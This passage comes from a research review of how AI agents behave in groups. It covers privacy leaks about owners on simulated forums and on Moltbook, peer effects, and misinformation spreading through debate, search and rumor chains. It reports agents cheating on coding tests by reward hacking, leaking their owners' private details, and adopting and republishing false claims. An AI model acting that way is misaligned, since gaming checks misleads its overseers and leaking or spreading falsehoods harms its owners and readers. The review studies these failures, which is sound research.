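Even with no peer effect, a leak would be followed by another 5.8% of the time, less than half of the observed 12.8%. But threads within a community could differ more than communities do. One thread might ask every agent to introduce its human, while another discusses file formats. If only 0.85% of replies, or about 690, were in threads where half of all replies contain leaks, thread topic could explain the whole pattern.

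| | Leak rate after a leak | Leak rate after a clean reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| No peer effect, 3.5% of replies in a community leaking at 16%, the rest at 1.3% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| No peer effect, 0.85% of replies in threads leaking at 50%, the rest at 1.39% | 12.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The last row is invented, and such threads may not exist, but it shows that the three published percentages are consistent with either a strong peer effect or none. Comparing replies within the same community would rule out the explanation in the second row. Ruling out the one in the third row would require changing the previous reply, keeping the rest of the thread the same, and seeing what the next agent writes.

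### The frozen platform

Priyanshu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they controlled what agents read. They froze a copy of the forum and put one agent on it at a time, so that nothing the agent wrote could change what it read later. They then planted posts in which fictitious agents casually disclosed details about their owners. Each had 20% more upvotes than the most popular post in its community.

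The researchers varied the number of planted posts across five levels. Level 1 had none, level 2 had one in the busiest community, level 3 had one in each of the three busiest, level 4 had one in each of the five busiest, and level 5 had one in every community. They tested five OpenAI models and two Google models with ten invented owners and limits of 10 to 50 tool calls. They also varied whether they instructed the agent not to disclose private information, and whether its account came subscribed to communities that matched its owner's interests. Covering every combination took 1,000 runs per model, or 7,000 in total.

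Because the researchers set the level, a rise in leakage from level 1 to level 5 would be causal evidence that disclosures by others make an agent leak more. Their paper breaks the results down by model, instruction, owner and length of run, but not by level. This comparison would need no new experiments, since the level of every run is known. Without it, the claim that leakage is contagious depends on the correlation between neighboring replies in the open simulation.

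The paper also reports that leakage generally increased with the number of tool calls. By 50 calls it had reached roughly 50% to 60% for several models and 20% to 30% for the stronger ones. Average leakage rates varied little by owner, from 27.8% to 36.4%. Priyanshu and colleagues argue from this, and from the differences between communities, that where an agent posts can matter as much as which model it runs on. That seems plausible, but agents in the open simulation chose where to post, and one already inclined to talk about its owner might prefer the introductions community.

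The instruction to keep quiet had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Leaking posts and replies, no instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

Across 500 runs per condition, GPT-5's leaking items fell from about 4.6 per run to about one with the instruction. None of the other six models had a large reduction. These are counts rather than rates, so they would also fall if a model wrote fewer posts under the instruction. The leakage rate stayed above 37.8% for most models despite the instruction.

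Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that social pressure makes instructions less effective. If so, the instruction should work better at level 1 than at level 5, but they don't report this comparison either. Instructions may simply be an imperfect safeguard with or without social pressure. Wang and Jiang (2026) even found that some instructions backfired in *AgentSocialBench*, a set of more than 300 simulated scenarios for agents that serve different people. When they taught agents how to put sensitive facts in vaguer terms, the agents sometimes brought up subjects they would otherwise have left alone.

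### Do agents leak more in company?

The other headline result compares leakage of 19.95% when models work in isolation with 45.3% on the forum, but the first number comes from a different benchmark that doesn't measure the same thing.

That benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), uses ten invented people, each with an average of 147 attributes and about 46 tasks. A typical task is to write to a landlord about the terms of a lease. The model receives all the person's attributes as memories from earlier conversations and writes a single message. GPT-5 labeled each attribute in advance as necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The benchmark counts only the labels on which all three viewpoints agree. In one violation, a model told a landlord that the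 tenant's nursing license had been suspended, and in another it gave a benefits office a divorce case number.

The violation rate in *CIMemories* is the share of attributes that a model reveals inappropriately at least once, in any task and in any of five attempts. If p is the chance of revealing an attribute in one message, the chance of revealing it at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attribute is off limits in about 26 tasks on average, which gives 130 messages over five attempts. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance per message would then produce a violation rate of 12%. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five attempts at each task. Because the rate of leakage "in isolation" depends on the number of messages, there is no single baseline to compare with the forum's rate.

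The 19.95% figure is the average of the final rates for GPT-5 (25.08%) and GPT-4o (14.82%). *CIMemories* also tested a third OpenAI model, o3, whose rate of 38.51% would raise the average to 26.1%. The forum percentages have a different denominator, because the judge there flagged whole posts and replies for ten broad kinds of information, and that judge was a different language model from the one used in *CIMemories*. Rerunning *CIMemories* would also be difficult because its public release lacks labels for a large part of the data, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

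*CIMemories* helps explain why instructions disappoint. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 prompts with increasingly strict wording about privacy. Violations fell, but so did the share of necessary facts that the model included. GPT-4o had the fewest violations of the eight models, but it also included the smallest share of necessary facts, at 44%. The models wrote single messages without other agents present, so peer pressure can't explain these results.

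Even if agents leak more on a forum than in *CIMemories*, disclosures by their peers might not be the cause. The recipients in *CIMemories* are mostly people such as doctors, lawyers and landlords, whereas the forum's readers are AI agents. That difference alone could increase leaks, even if no other agent on the forum disclosed anything private. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) compared prompts for 222 sensitive scenarios and found that models leaked up to 23 percentage points more when the prompt presented the recipient as an AI agent.

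*AgentSocialBench* gives a more direct reason to doubt that company by itself increases leakage. Wang and Jiang tested eight models, without any privacy instruction, in settings with different numbers of participants:

| Setting | Range of leak rates across models |
|---|---|
| Several agents working for the same owner | 40% to 67% |
| An agent passing messages between two people | 21% to 30% |
| Agents of two different owners | 14% to 29% |
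| Group chat | 16% to 30% |
| Agents competing with one another | 8% to 10% |

Agents leaked about as much in group chats as in conversations between two parties, and they leaked most in a setting that involved only one owner's agents. The definition of a leak varies somewhat between settings, so small differences mean little. These agents also had a task to complete and at most 15 rounds of conversation, while the forum agents browsed freely and had much more to read. Still, what an agent has to coordinate, and with whom, seems to affect leakage more than the number of participants does.

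### Experiments that control the peer

Nobody seems to have repeated the forum experiment yet. Three other groups have changed what an agent or a simulated person saw and measured the response, but none studied agents on a forum disclosing secrets about their owners.

The experiment closest to disclosure is in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), which simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its notes on earlier sessions, it often mentioned something it knew or assumed about the user, and the user often confirmed it or let it pass. The researchers deleted the assistant's mentions of some attributes and kept its mentions of others. Over ten sessions, users stated the exact value for the first time for 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were kept, compared with 37 of every 1,000 whose mentions were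 all deleted.

The forum study has no intervention like this one, which shows that one disclosure can lead to another. The mechanism is different, though, because a user who confirms a statement about themselves is answering truthfully, while a forum agent that reads about a stranger's knee has no statement to confirm. The timing of the effect may be more relevant, since deleting the mentions reduced later disclosure about twice as much as Kaneko and colleagues had predicted from its effect on a single turn. If forum agents save what they read in the same way, the figure of 0.11 successors per leak could be too low, because it covers only the next reply.

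The clearest test of peer effects among agents concerns cheating. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task that it couldn't solve honestly, because one of the automatic tests contradicted the instructions. A scripted fourth teammate said that it had cheated, said that it had reported the faulty test and left it failing, or said nothing. The researchers chose which version of the teammate each team got and registered their hypotheses in advance.

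Agents cheated 66.2% of the time with the cheating teammate, 62.9% with the silent one and 55.7% with the honest one. The raw difference between the first two is small partly because some models have little room to change. In an earlier study of the same seven models, two never cheated and one always did. In the statistical analysis, a cheating teammate roughly doubled the odds of cheating (odds ratio 1.96). On the forum, the odds of leaking were nine times as high after a leak as after a clean reply. Cheating on a test and talking about one's owner are different behaviors, so the peer effects may differ. But the much smaller effect in the randomized experiment makes it more likely that topics explain part of the forum result.

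The honest teammate had a larger effect than the cheating one. The forum study has no neutral baseline like the silent teammate, because a reply that leaks nothing might itself set a good example. Some of the gap between 12.8% and 1.6% could therefore come from leak-free replies making the next agent more careful.

Learning that a behavior will be rewarded may influence agents as much as seeing another agent do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), cheating spread through teams of coding agents after an automated check accepted a single cheat, though the agents seldom cheated when working alone. It also spread from neighbor to neighbor in networks of 256 agents. But single agents with no record of anyone else's work also cheated after they read one sentence about how the check accepted solutions.

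On a forum, upvotes can serve as that kind of approval. The posts that Priyanshu and colleagues planted on the frozen platform always contained a disclosure and had the highest score in the community, so even a clear rise in leakage from level 1 to level 5 could mean either that agents were copying their peers or that they were copying whatever was popular. Planting the same disclosures with hardly any votes, along with posts that disclose nothing but are just as popular as the originals, would separate the two explanations.

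## Experiments with false claims: adoption, persistence and distortion

Unlike the experiments on leaks, experiments with false claims have to account for what agents believe, and they measure it in two quite different kinds of study.

Some researchers give AI agents a task, expose them to false information and observe how they respond. Others assign each agent a human role, such as a parent or a left-wing voter, and hope to learn how rumors spread among people. If half the agents adopt a false claim, that is direct evidence about AI agents in the first kind of study, but in the second it may only show that a language model is good at simulating a gullible person.

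### What one false passage does

In the first kind of study, a false claim can spread without any agent lying. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were all trying to answer correctly, although some had read a misleading passage. A language model wrote a false fact for each of 1,142 questions and rewrote it in eight styles, including rumor, hoax and satire, for a total of 10,278 passages. The questions covered common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment, and three open-weight models answered them.

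A false passage that was relevant to the question reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler typically reduced it by at most 6 points. Style made little difference, and a conspiracy theory misled the agents about as often as a plain false statement. The agents seem to have treated the passage simply as information. The prompt encouraged this by presenting the passage as extra information, with no hint that it might be wrong.

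### Why debate looks more robust than it is

Developers often have several agents discuss a question, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Becker and colleagues let teams of three debate for up to five turns after none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. Teams with one misinformed agent stayed fairly accurate, so the other two agents appeared to have corrected it.

To check this, the researchers had three copies of the same model answer separately, with as many of them given the passage as in the debate, and took a majority vote. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debaters also decided by voting.

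A vote can look robust even if the agents never discuss the question. Suppose each question has two possible answers, an uninformed agent is right 80% of the time, a misinformed one is right 30% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Misinformed agents out of three | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 22% |

When one of the three agents is misinformed, the group is right 74% of the time because the other two usually outvote that agent, which hasn't learned anything from them. Unlike a silent vote, a discussion gives the misinformed agent a chance to persuade one of the others.

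Debate helped when most or all of the agents had read the false passage, beating the silent vote by up to 24 points when the debaters voted and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the team's consensus. Two of the models gained on every kind of question, but Llama 3.3 gained only on some and did worse than the silent vote on common sense. Debate may have helped partly because a well-informed minority has more influence than a misinformed one. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. This can't explain why debate helped even when all three had read the false passage. Those teams still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

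Misinformed agents had more chances to convert their peers because they disagreed with them much more often (50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents). When a disagreement occurred, an uninformed agent was no more likely to switch to a misinformed agent's answer than to an uninformed peer's. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

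Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn that the extra information might be unreliable recovered part of the lost accuracy. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. It helped less when only one agent was misinformed, because the majority was often right anyway.

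Becker and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when the passage was true or absent. The changes ranged from −6 to +3 points, but with only about 100 to 150 questions per task, a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The debates also used only passages that two other language models had confirmed as misleading. These did more damage than the average passage, so ordinary misinformation would probably have smaller effects.

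### When one agent lies

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also studies agents as themselves but adds a deliberate liar. In each of its 120 stories, an object moves from place to place, and five agents each see part of its journey. Together they have enough evidence to work out where the object ends up. In one story, the agents Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip go into the green pantry at the end.

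Each story had one agent in Hannah's role and four others. A majority of those four found the right location in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, but in 14.2% when the agent in Hannah's role lied. These results came from three recent models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5.

Yan and colleagues separately counted how often agents cited a witness, endorsed the witness's account and voted for the resulting location. Agents who hadn't seen the last move cited the liar and the honest witness about equally often, so citation counts alone would not have shown that they came to favor the false account. By the end, 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false account and only 25.4% the true one.

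This doesn't necessarily mean that agents prefer falsehoods, because some of the lies were very hard to refute. In a third of the stories, the liar accepted the true last move and invented another one after it. Hannah, for example, might say that the turnip went into the pantry and then back into the green bottle. Lucas didn't see that second move, but he can't rule it out. Anyone who believes both witnesses will get the wrong answer. These invented moves did the most damage. Lies about the order of events, which contradicted the honest witness, mostly left the group without a majority.

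In a further test with GPT-5.5, the lie still misled groups when the liar testified once and left before the discussion. A majority of agents found the truth in about 31% of runs, compared with 77.5% when the departing agent had said nothing useful. In the final round, 273 of the 480 remaining agents, all of them honest, still cited the lie, and 197 endorsed it.

### Claims that outlast their source

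In those discussions, the liar's testimony was only a few rounds old, but on a platform, agents may also save a claim in memory and publish it where others can find it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents both abilities in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They call the result a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, named after the common but mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. The agents again represent only themselves. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) had already found that nearly all the agents it tested were vulnerable to the effect, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects.

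Yu and colleagues wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, ranging from ordinary to impossible. For each claim, one agent had instructions to promote it to five honest agents. In every round, each agent searched a small simulated web, read its neighbors' messages, stated whether it accepted the claim and updated its private memory. The promoter published an article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim. These articles then appeared in everyone's search results.

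The table shows results for six of the ten models when all agents could message one another. The last column covers a follow-up with 260 of the claims. The researchers asked each honest agent for three recommendations, for example of fitness bands, and checked whether the invented item was among them.

| Model | Accepted the claim with no exposure | Accepted it after ten rounds | Recommended the invented item |
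|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 15.6% |

One trial with GPT-5.5 shows how this can happen. The false claim was that Xiaomi had released a fitness band called the Rowan in 2022. In the first round, one honest agent found the promoter's article along with two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered that it was uncertain, because only one source mentioned the Rowan and the evidence wasn't independent. A round later, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the promoter and two by honest agents that had accepted the claim. A neighbor had also told it that the claim was true. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article. It had treated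 the three articles as independent evidence, although they all repeated what the promoter had made up.

Search accounted for most of the spread. With Qwen3-8B, 85.0% of agents accepted the claim when search was their only source of information, compared with 27.5% when they could only talk to one another. With search, conversation and memory combined, 84.4% accepted it. The agents were all searching the same web, which probably explains why the pattern of who could message whom hardly affected the final result for most models. One exposure was usually enough for a claim to be accepted. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of claims when only one of ten search results supported them.

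Accepting a claim like the one about the Rowan isn't unreasonable, since companies release new products all the time and a model can't know about all of them. Accepting impossible claims is harder to justify. The four Qwen models accepted, on average, 82% of the claims that Yu and colleagues classified as impossible, a category that includes a claim about the largest prime number.

To test persistence, the researchers silenced the promoter from round 5 and let the honest agents continue until round 10. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. When the promoter stayed active, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher. Silencing the source therefore had very little effect once other agents had published the claim, although corrections did reduce acceptance. The researchers tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment also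 can't show whether memory alone would sustain a false belief, because the promoter's articles stayed online and agents that believed the claim could write new ones.

### Specialists, job titles and networks

In most of these groups, all the honest agents ran on the same language model. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a mix of models changes the outcome. Its simulator, CoevolveSim, connects 48 agents that judge statements about medicines, such as the false claim that the hormone ethinylestradiol is a treatment for dry cough. In each of ten rounds, an agent sees how many of its neighbors agree, disagree or are unsure, along with their job titles. The researchers then measure the agent's belief by the probabilities its model assigns to the answers "correct", "incorrect" and "neither". Although the agents have job titles, the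 study is about how language models influence one another, not how people do.

Savcisens and colleagues compared four kinds of group across 2,560 runs. When all agents had the same model and title, they started with the same belief and hardly changed it. Random titles such as "chemist" or "clinical physician" made individual agents change their beliefs more, but the agents often changed back. The share of agents holding the most common belief rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. It had little room to rise because 65% of these runs began with complete agreement.

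Specialist models, which had extra training in fields such as medicine or mathematics, made a much larger difference. Agreement in these groups began at about 70% and rose by 17 to 19 points. Some agents consistently influenced their neighbors more than others did. Giving each specialist a title that matched its training had no detectable further effect on agreement. The network's structure changed the size of some effects but never their direction.

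The experiment shows what makes agents converge, but not whether they converge on the truth, because a group that unanimously recommends ethinylestradiol for a cough would get a perfect score for consensus. All the models also belonged to one family and had the same size, so groups that combine models from different companies could differ more.

### What retelling does to a story

In the experiments so far, a claim stays much the same while agents decide whether to accept it. Rumors among people also change in retelling. The classic evidence comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). In their serial-reproduction experiments, one person described a picture to a second person who couldn't see it, the second described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings.

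Allport and Postman called this loss leveling. The details that survived became more prominent (sharpening), and people altered them to fit their own expectations (assimilation). Assimilation can make a story false rather than just incomplete. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man, and in more than half of the chains that began with it, someone eventually said the Black man was holding the razor.

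*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used much longer chains, with agents standing in for people. GPT-4o rewrote each of ten short news articles 30 times in a row, playing one of 21 characters such as a young parent, a religious leader or an investigative journalist. After every rewrite, another agent checked whether it could still find the answers to ten factual questions in the text. The misinformation index is the number of answers it couldn't find, and each chain's score is the average over its rewrites. The researchers labeled a score of up to 1 as factual error, up to 3 as a lie and anything higher as propaganda.

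When the same character did all 30 rewrites, 66 of 210 chains reached the propaganda level. Experts and neutral news agencies preserved the facts best, while young parents lost an average of 5.5 out of ten. In the worst chains, most of the loss happened in the first ten rewrites. When the researchers mixed characters at random, 179 of 210 chains reached the propaganda level.

These labels are misleading because the index doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a false one. An accurate one-sentence summary that leaves out four of the ten facts would count as propaganda. In Allport and Postman's terms, the index can't separate leveling from assimilation. The characters' instructions also called for some of the distortion. The left-wing character, for example, had to highlight inequality and corporate exploitation whatever the article was about.

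The poor results of the mixed chains don't require any special interaction between characters either. Suppose careful characters never lose a certain fact, careless ones drop it in 10% of their rewrites, and nobody can restore it. The fact always survives 30 careful rewrites and survives 30 careless ones 4% of the time, for an average of 52%. In a chain with 15 of each, it survives only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). A single careless rewrite can lose a fact that every earlier character kept, so spreading careless characters across every chain does more damage than confining them to some of the chains.

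How faithfully agents retell a story also depends on their prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain, with instructions to match the original "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out a problem with measuring drift, which is that most research on such chains uses translations or social content instead of facts that a program can check.

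### Agents as stand-ins for people

The best-known simulation of people with language models is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Twenty-five agents lived in a small virtual town, and the researchers gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it. This showed that news could spread through ordinary, unscripted conversations, but the news was true and came from a friendly source, so the result is limited evidence of how false rumors spread.

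In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini agents names, jobs, personalities and a stated willingness to believe and spread rumors. They then tested how four rumors spread through three artificial networks of 100 agents and a real Facebook network of 168. One rumor was that somebody had found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone, and another was that the former Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu was still alive. Depending on the setup, a rumor reached between 0% and 83% of the agents.

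Rumors generally spread furthest when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. The dinosaur rumor spread well, but agents mostly rejected the rumors about history and engineering, perhaps because the model had already learned the facts in training. That is a problem when an agent stands in for a person who may not know those facts.

Hu and colleagues also report that rumors spread least on the Facebook network and suggest that its many connections exposed agents to more varied information. But every simulation lasted 500 turns, and only one agent posted and updated its beliefs in each turn. Agents therefore averaged five turns each on the smaller networks but only three on the Facebook network, which could explain some of the difference. The personality result is even less informative, because agents accepted more rumors when their instructions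 told them to accept rumors readily, as one would expect of any model that follows instructions. The study does not compare its results with real human rumors.

The main strength of *RumorSphere* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is that it compares simulated changes in opinion with Twitter data on three controversies, about the moon landing, Xinjiang cotton and Donald Trump's alleged links to Russia. Its simulator can handle a million agents because most of them follow a simple numerical rule. An agent switches to a language model only when it has enough contacts and their opinions conflict sharply. On average, the simulator's error was 26.5% smaller than that of the best competing methods. The correlation between simulated and real opinion over time was 0.54 for the moon landing, 0.94 for Xinjiang cotton and 0.75 for Trump and Russia.

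This agreement shows that the whole system, including its network, rules and starting opinions, can reproduce how average opinion changed in three known cases. It doesn't show that individual agents make decisions as people do, because very different mechanisms can produce similar curves. On the Trump data, a rule-based model from 2002 with no language model had a correlation of 0.71. Its error was only slightly larger than RumorSphere's and smaller than those of all three competing simulators that used language models. On the moon landing data, another rule-based model had a marginally higher correlation than RumorSphere (0.55).

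The simulation's agreement with human opinion also depends heavily on the researchers' choices. When Liu and colleagues replaced RumorSphere's network with other standard types in the Xinjiang cotton simulation, the error at least doubled. Matching human opinion also isn't evidence of how real AI agents handle rumors, especially in a simulation where most agents don't use a language model.

*The PIMMUR Principles*, based on an audit of 576 simulations of human behavior, raises a broader objection that if agents recognise an experiment, they might act out the expected result. Given the instructions from these studies, six recent language models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The models also rated about half of the prompts as steering agents more than necessary.

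In one fake-news simulation, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. The original simulation therefore largely measured how well agents followed the prompt.

### Repeating, answering and acting

Cascade models usually have a single state called adoption, but these experiments measure several different things that could count as adoption.

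| Study | Agents represent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Themselves | The answer to a question |
| Yan and colleagues | Themselves | Citing a claim, endorsing it and voting for it |
| Yu and colleagues | Themselves | Saying "accept", and later recommending the item |
| Savcisens and colleagues | Themselves | The probability of each possible answer |
| Maurya and colleagues | People | Facts that survive in a rewritten text |
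| Park and colleagues | People | Knowing about the party, and going to it |
| Hu and colleagues | People | The agent's own report of its belief |
| Liu and colleagues, *RumorSphere* | People | An opinion score from −1 to 1 |

These measures can give very different results even within one experiment. How often an agent repeats a claim may not show whether it believes the claim. Yan and colleagues' agents cited the honest witness as often as the liar but endorsed the liar far more. An agent may also accept a claim without acting on it. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the invented claims but recommended the invented item only 15.3% of the time, though the two percentages cover different sets of claims, and an agent can believe that a product exists without thinking it is one of the three best. In Park and colleagues' town, only five of the 12 agents invited to the party came.

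A rumor that "reached 80% of agents" in one study may therefore have had less effect than one that reached 30% in another. An agent's owner has the most to lose when the agent acts on a false claim, for example by installing the wrong version of software. The closest agents came to such an action in these experiments was recommending a product that doesn't exist.

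## What agents on Moltbook revealed about their owners

In the simulations of leaks, researchers could check every disclosure against the private facts they had invented. Outside observers can't do this on Moltbook because they don't know what a real owner's agent has in its files. Luo and colleagues therefore used public text to measure whether agents write like their owners and whether they post things about their owners that look private.

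### How closely agents resembled their owners

Most agents that post on Moltbook have a public link to their owner's X account, so Luo and colleagues could compare agents' posts with their owners' tweets. They collected posts from the site's first week, up to February 2, and as many as ten recent tweets per owner, excluding the standard tweet that owners post to claim an agent. Their dataset contained 10,659 agent-owner pairs, with 44,588 posts and 69,559 tweets.

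They calculated 43 features for each owner and each agent. Six cover topics such as cryptocurrency, seven cover moral and political values, twelve cover sentiment and emotion, and eighteen cover style, such as word length and the share of capital letters. For each feature, they ranked the owners and agents separately and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship.

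The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features, but always weak. The highest was 0.174, for capital letters, and the median across all 43 was 0.067. Ten tweets are a noisy record of a person, though, and Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that one person's style correlates at only 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms. When they paired agents with random owners, the correlations for those 37 features were lower, so the resemblance doesn't just come from everyone on Moltbook discussing the same things.

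It is less clear how the resemblance arises. The roughly half of agents with no public bio resembled their owners about as much as the rest did. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect also tended to resemble them in others. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, but they couldn't see the private configuration files, and one thorough file might produce the same pattern. Agents might also have influenced their owners. Luo and colleagues rule this out in their introduction because the tweets came first, but they collected each owner's latest tweets as of February 7, regardless of when the agent had started, and someone excited about a new agent may well tweet about AI that week.

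To get a single score for each pair, they expressed each feature as the number of standard deviations above or below average, separately for owners and agents. If h and a are the resulting lists of 43 numbers for an owner and an agent, the score is:

resemblance = (h · a) / (|h| × |a|)

With only two features, an owner with values of +1 and +2 and an agent with values of +2 and +1 would score (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. A score of 0 means no resemblance. The actual pairs averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

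### How many agents revealed something

To find disclosures, Luo and colleagues gave each post to Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. They asked it whether the post revealed any of six kinds of information about the owner, and told it to ignore what agents wrote about themselves and to answer no when in doubt. They counted only disclosures the model rated high-confidence, and dropped any category that already appeared in the agent's bio.

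| Information about the owner | Agents that revealed it | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 2,906 | 27.3% |
| Location | 1,288 | 12.1% |
| Relationships | 645 | 6.1% |
| Routines | 487 | 4.6% |
| Finances | 428 | 4.0% |
| Health | 105 | 1.0% |
| Any of the six | 3,685 | 34.6% |

The 34.6% figure therefore mostly reflects disclosures of owners' jobs. Disclosures like the one about Ruth's clinic appointment came from about one agent in a hundred. The bio filter also doesn't remove facts that owners publish elsewhere, so a post that names a job counts as a disclosure even if the owner advertises that job on X. Under contextual integrity, such a post would often be a proper flow of information.

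Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. They agreed with 331 of 376 high-confidence flags (88%) and 132 of 224 medium-confidence ones (59%). They also found six disclosures among 361 posts that the model hadn't flagged (1.7%). By their standard, the reported share of 14% is probably too low. If these rates hold for all the posts, about 8,000 (18%) revealed something about an owner.

The share of agents that revealed something about their owners depends on how much the agents posted. The median agent had written only two posts. Among agents with at least five, 47.9% had revealed something. If every post had the same independent 14% chance of a disclosure, 53% of agents with just five posts would have revealed something, so disclosures seem to come disproportionately from certain agents. The 34.6% figure covers only one week of posts, and a longer study would almost certainly find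 a higher share. Luo and colleagues also left out comments, which greatly outnumber posts on Moltbook.

### Were the details true?

The raters compared posts with the agents' bios, but this can't show whether a detail is true. Language models readily make up plausible details, and a forum full of stories about "my human" encourages this. One post in the study describes a report that the agent delivers at 06:25 every morning, with the weather for the owner's children and the store ranking of an app he made. It's hard to see why a model would invent that. Another mentions 3 a.m. anxiety and complaints about a partner's loud breathing, which could describe almost anyone or be made up.

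Luo and colleagues also describe three agents that posted about matters such as lawsuits, chronic pain and mental health treatment, none of which appeared in their owners' tweets. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have revealed secrets or made these details up. An invented illness would be a false rumor about a real person whose X account is one click away.

Invented details might also explain part of the gap between the 14% of posts here and the roughly 3% on the simulated forum of Priyanshu and colleagues, where the judge compared each post with its author's profile. The categories differ too, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Comparing the jobs and cities in agents' posts with those on their owners' X profiles would be a partial check on whether the disclosures are true. If they matched far more often than they did for randomly paired agents and owners, many of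 the disclosures would have to be true.

It is just as uncertain whether the owners wanted the details published. Luo and colleagues point out that 47.4% of the disclosing posts had a negative or mocking tone, which an owner is unlikely to have asked for. This is weak evidence, because the software that judged tone doesn't seem to recognise a plain statement of fact. It classified only 1.2% of the posts as neutral, although most mentioned an occupation.

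### Does resemblance predict disclosure?

Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to reveal something about them. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of disclosure, after adjusting for factors such as the number and length of posts. Among 1,000 agents, that means about 359 would disclose something instead of 346. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but does little to help predict which agents will disclose. In the same model, one standard deviation more resemblance is associated with about 7% higher odds of disclosure, compared with about 40% for writing three posts instead of one.

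The true link may be stronger, because measurement noise tends to make it look weaker. Among owners with a full ten tweets, the estimate was 3.40 points, but those owners may differ from the others in other ways.

Shared subject matter could produce the link even if no private habits carry over from owner to agent. If a developer tweets about code and the agent posts that it helps its human build Android apps, the post makes the pair more alike on the topic of software development and also counts as revealing an occupation. About three quarters of disclosing posts mention an occupation, so this overlap might account for much of such a small effect. A separate regression for health disclosures would be a better test, although only 105 agents made them.

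Luo and colleagues prefer another explanation, that agents that know more about their owners both resemble them more and have more to reveal. If so, making an agent write less like its owner wouldn't protect anyone, because the risk comes from what the agent knows.

A third possibility is that some owners wrote the posts themselves. Such posts would resemble the owners' tweets, and any personal details might be deliberate. Luo and colleagues tried to remove these accounts by looking at posting times. Their stricter filter removed 2,142 agents with irregular gaps between posts, which they describe as a fifth of the sample. But the filter needs at least three posts, and only 4,197 agents had that many. It removed about half of those agents, and the 6,462 with too few posts to test passed automatically.

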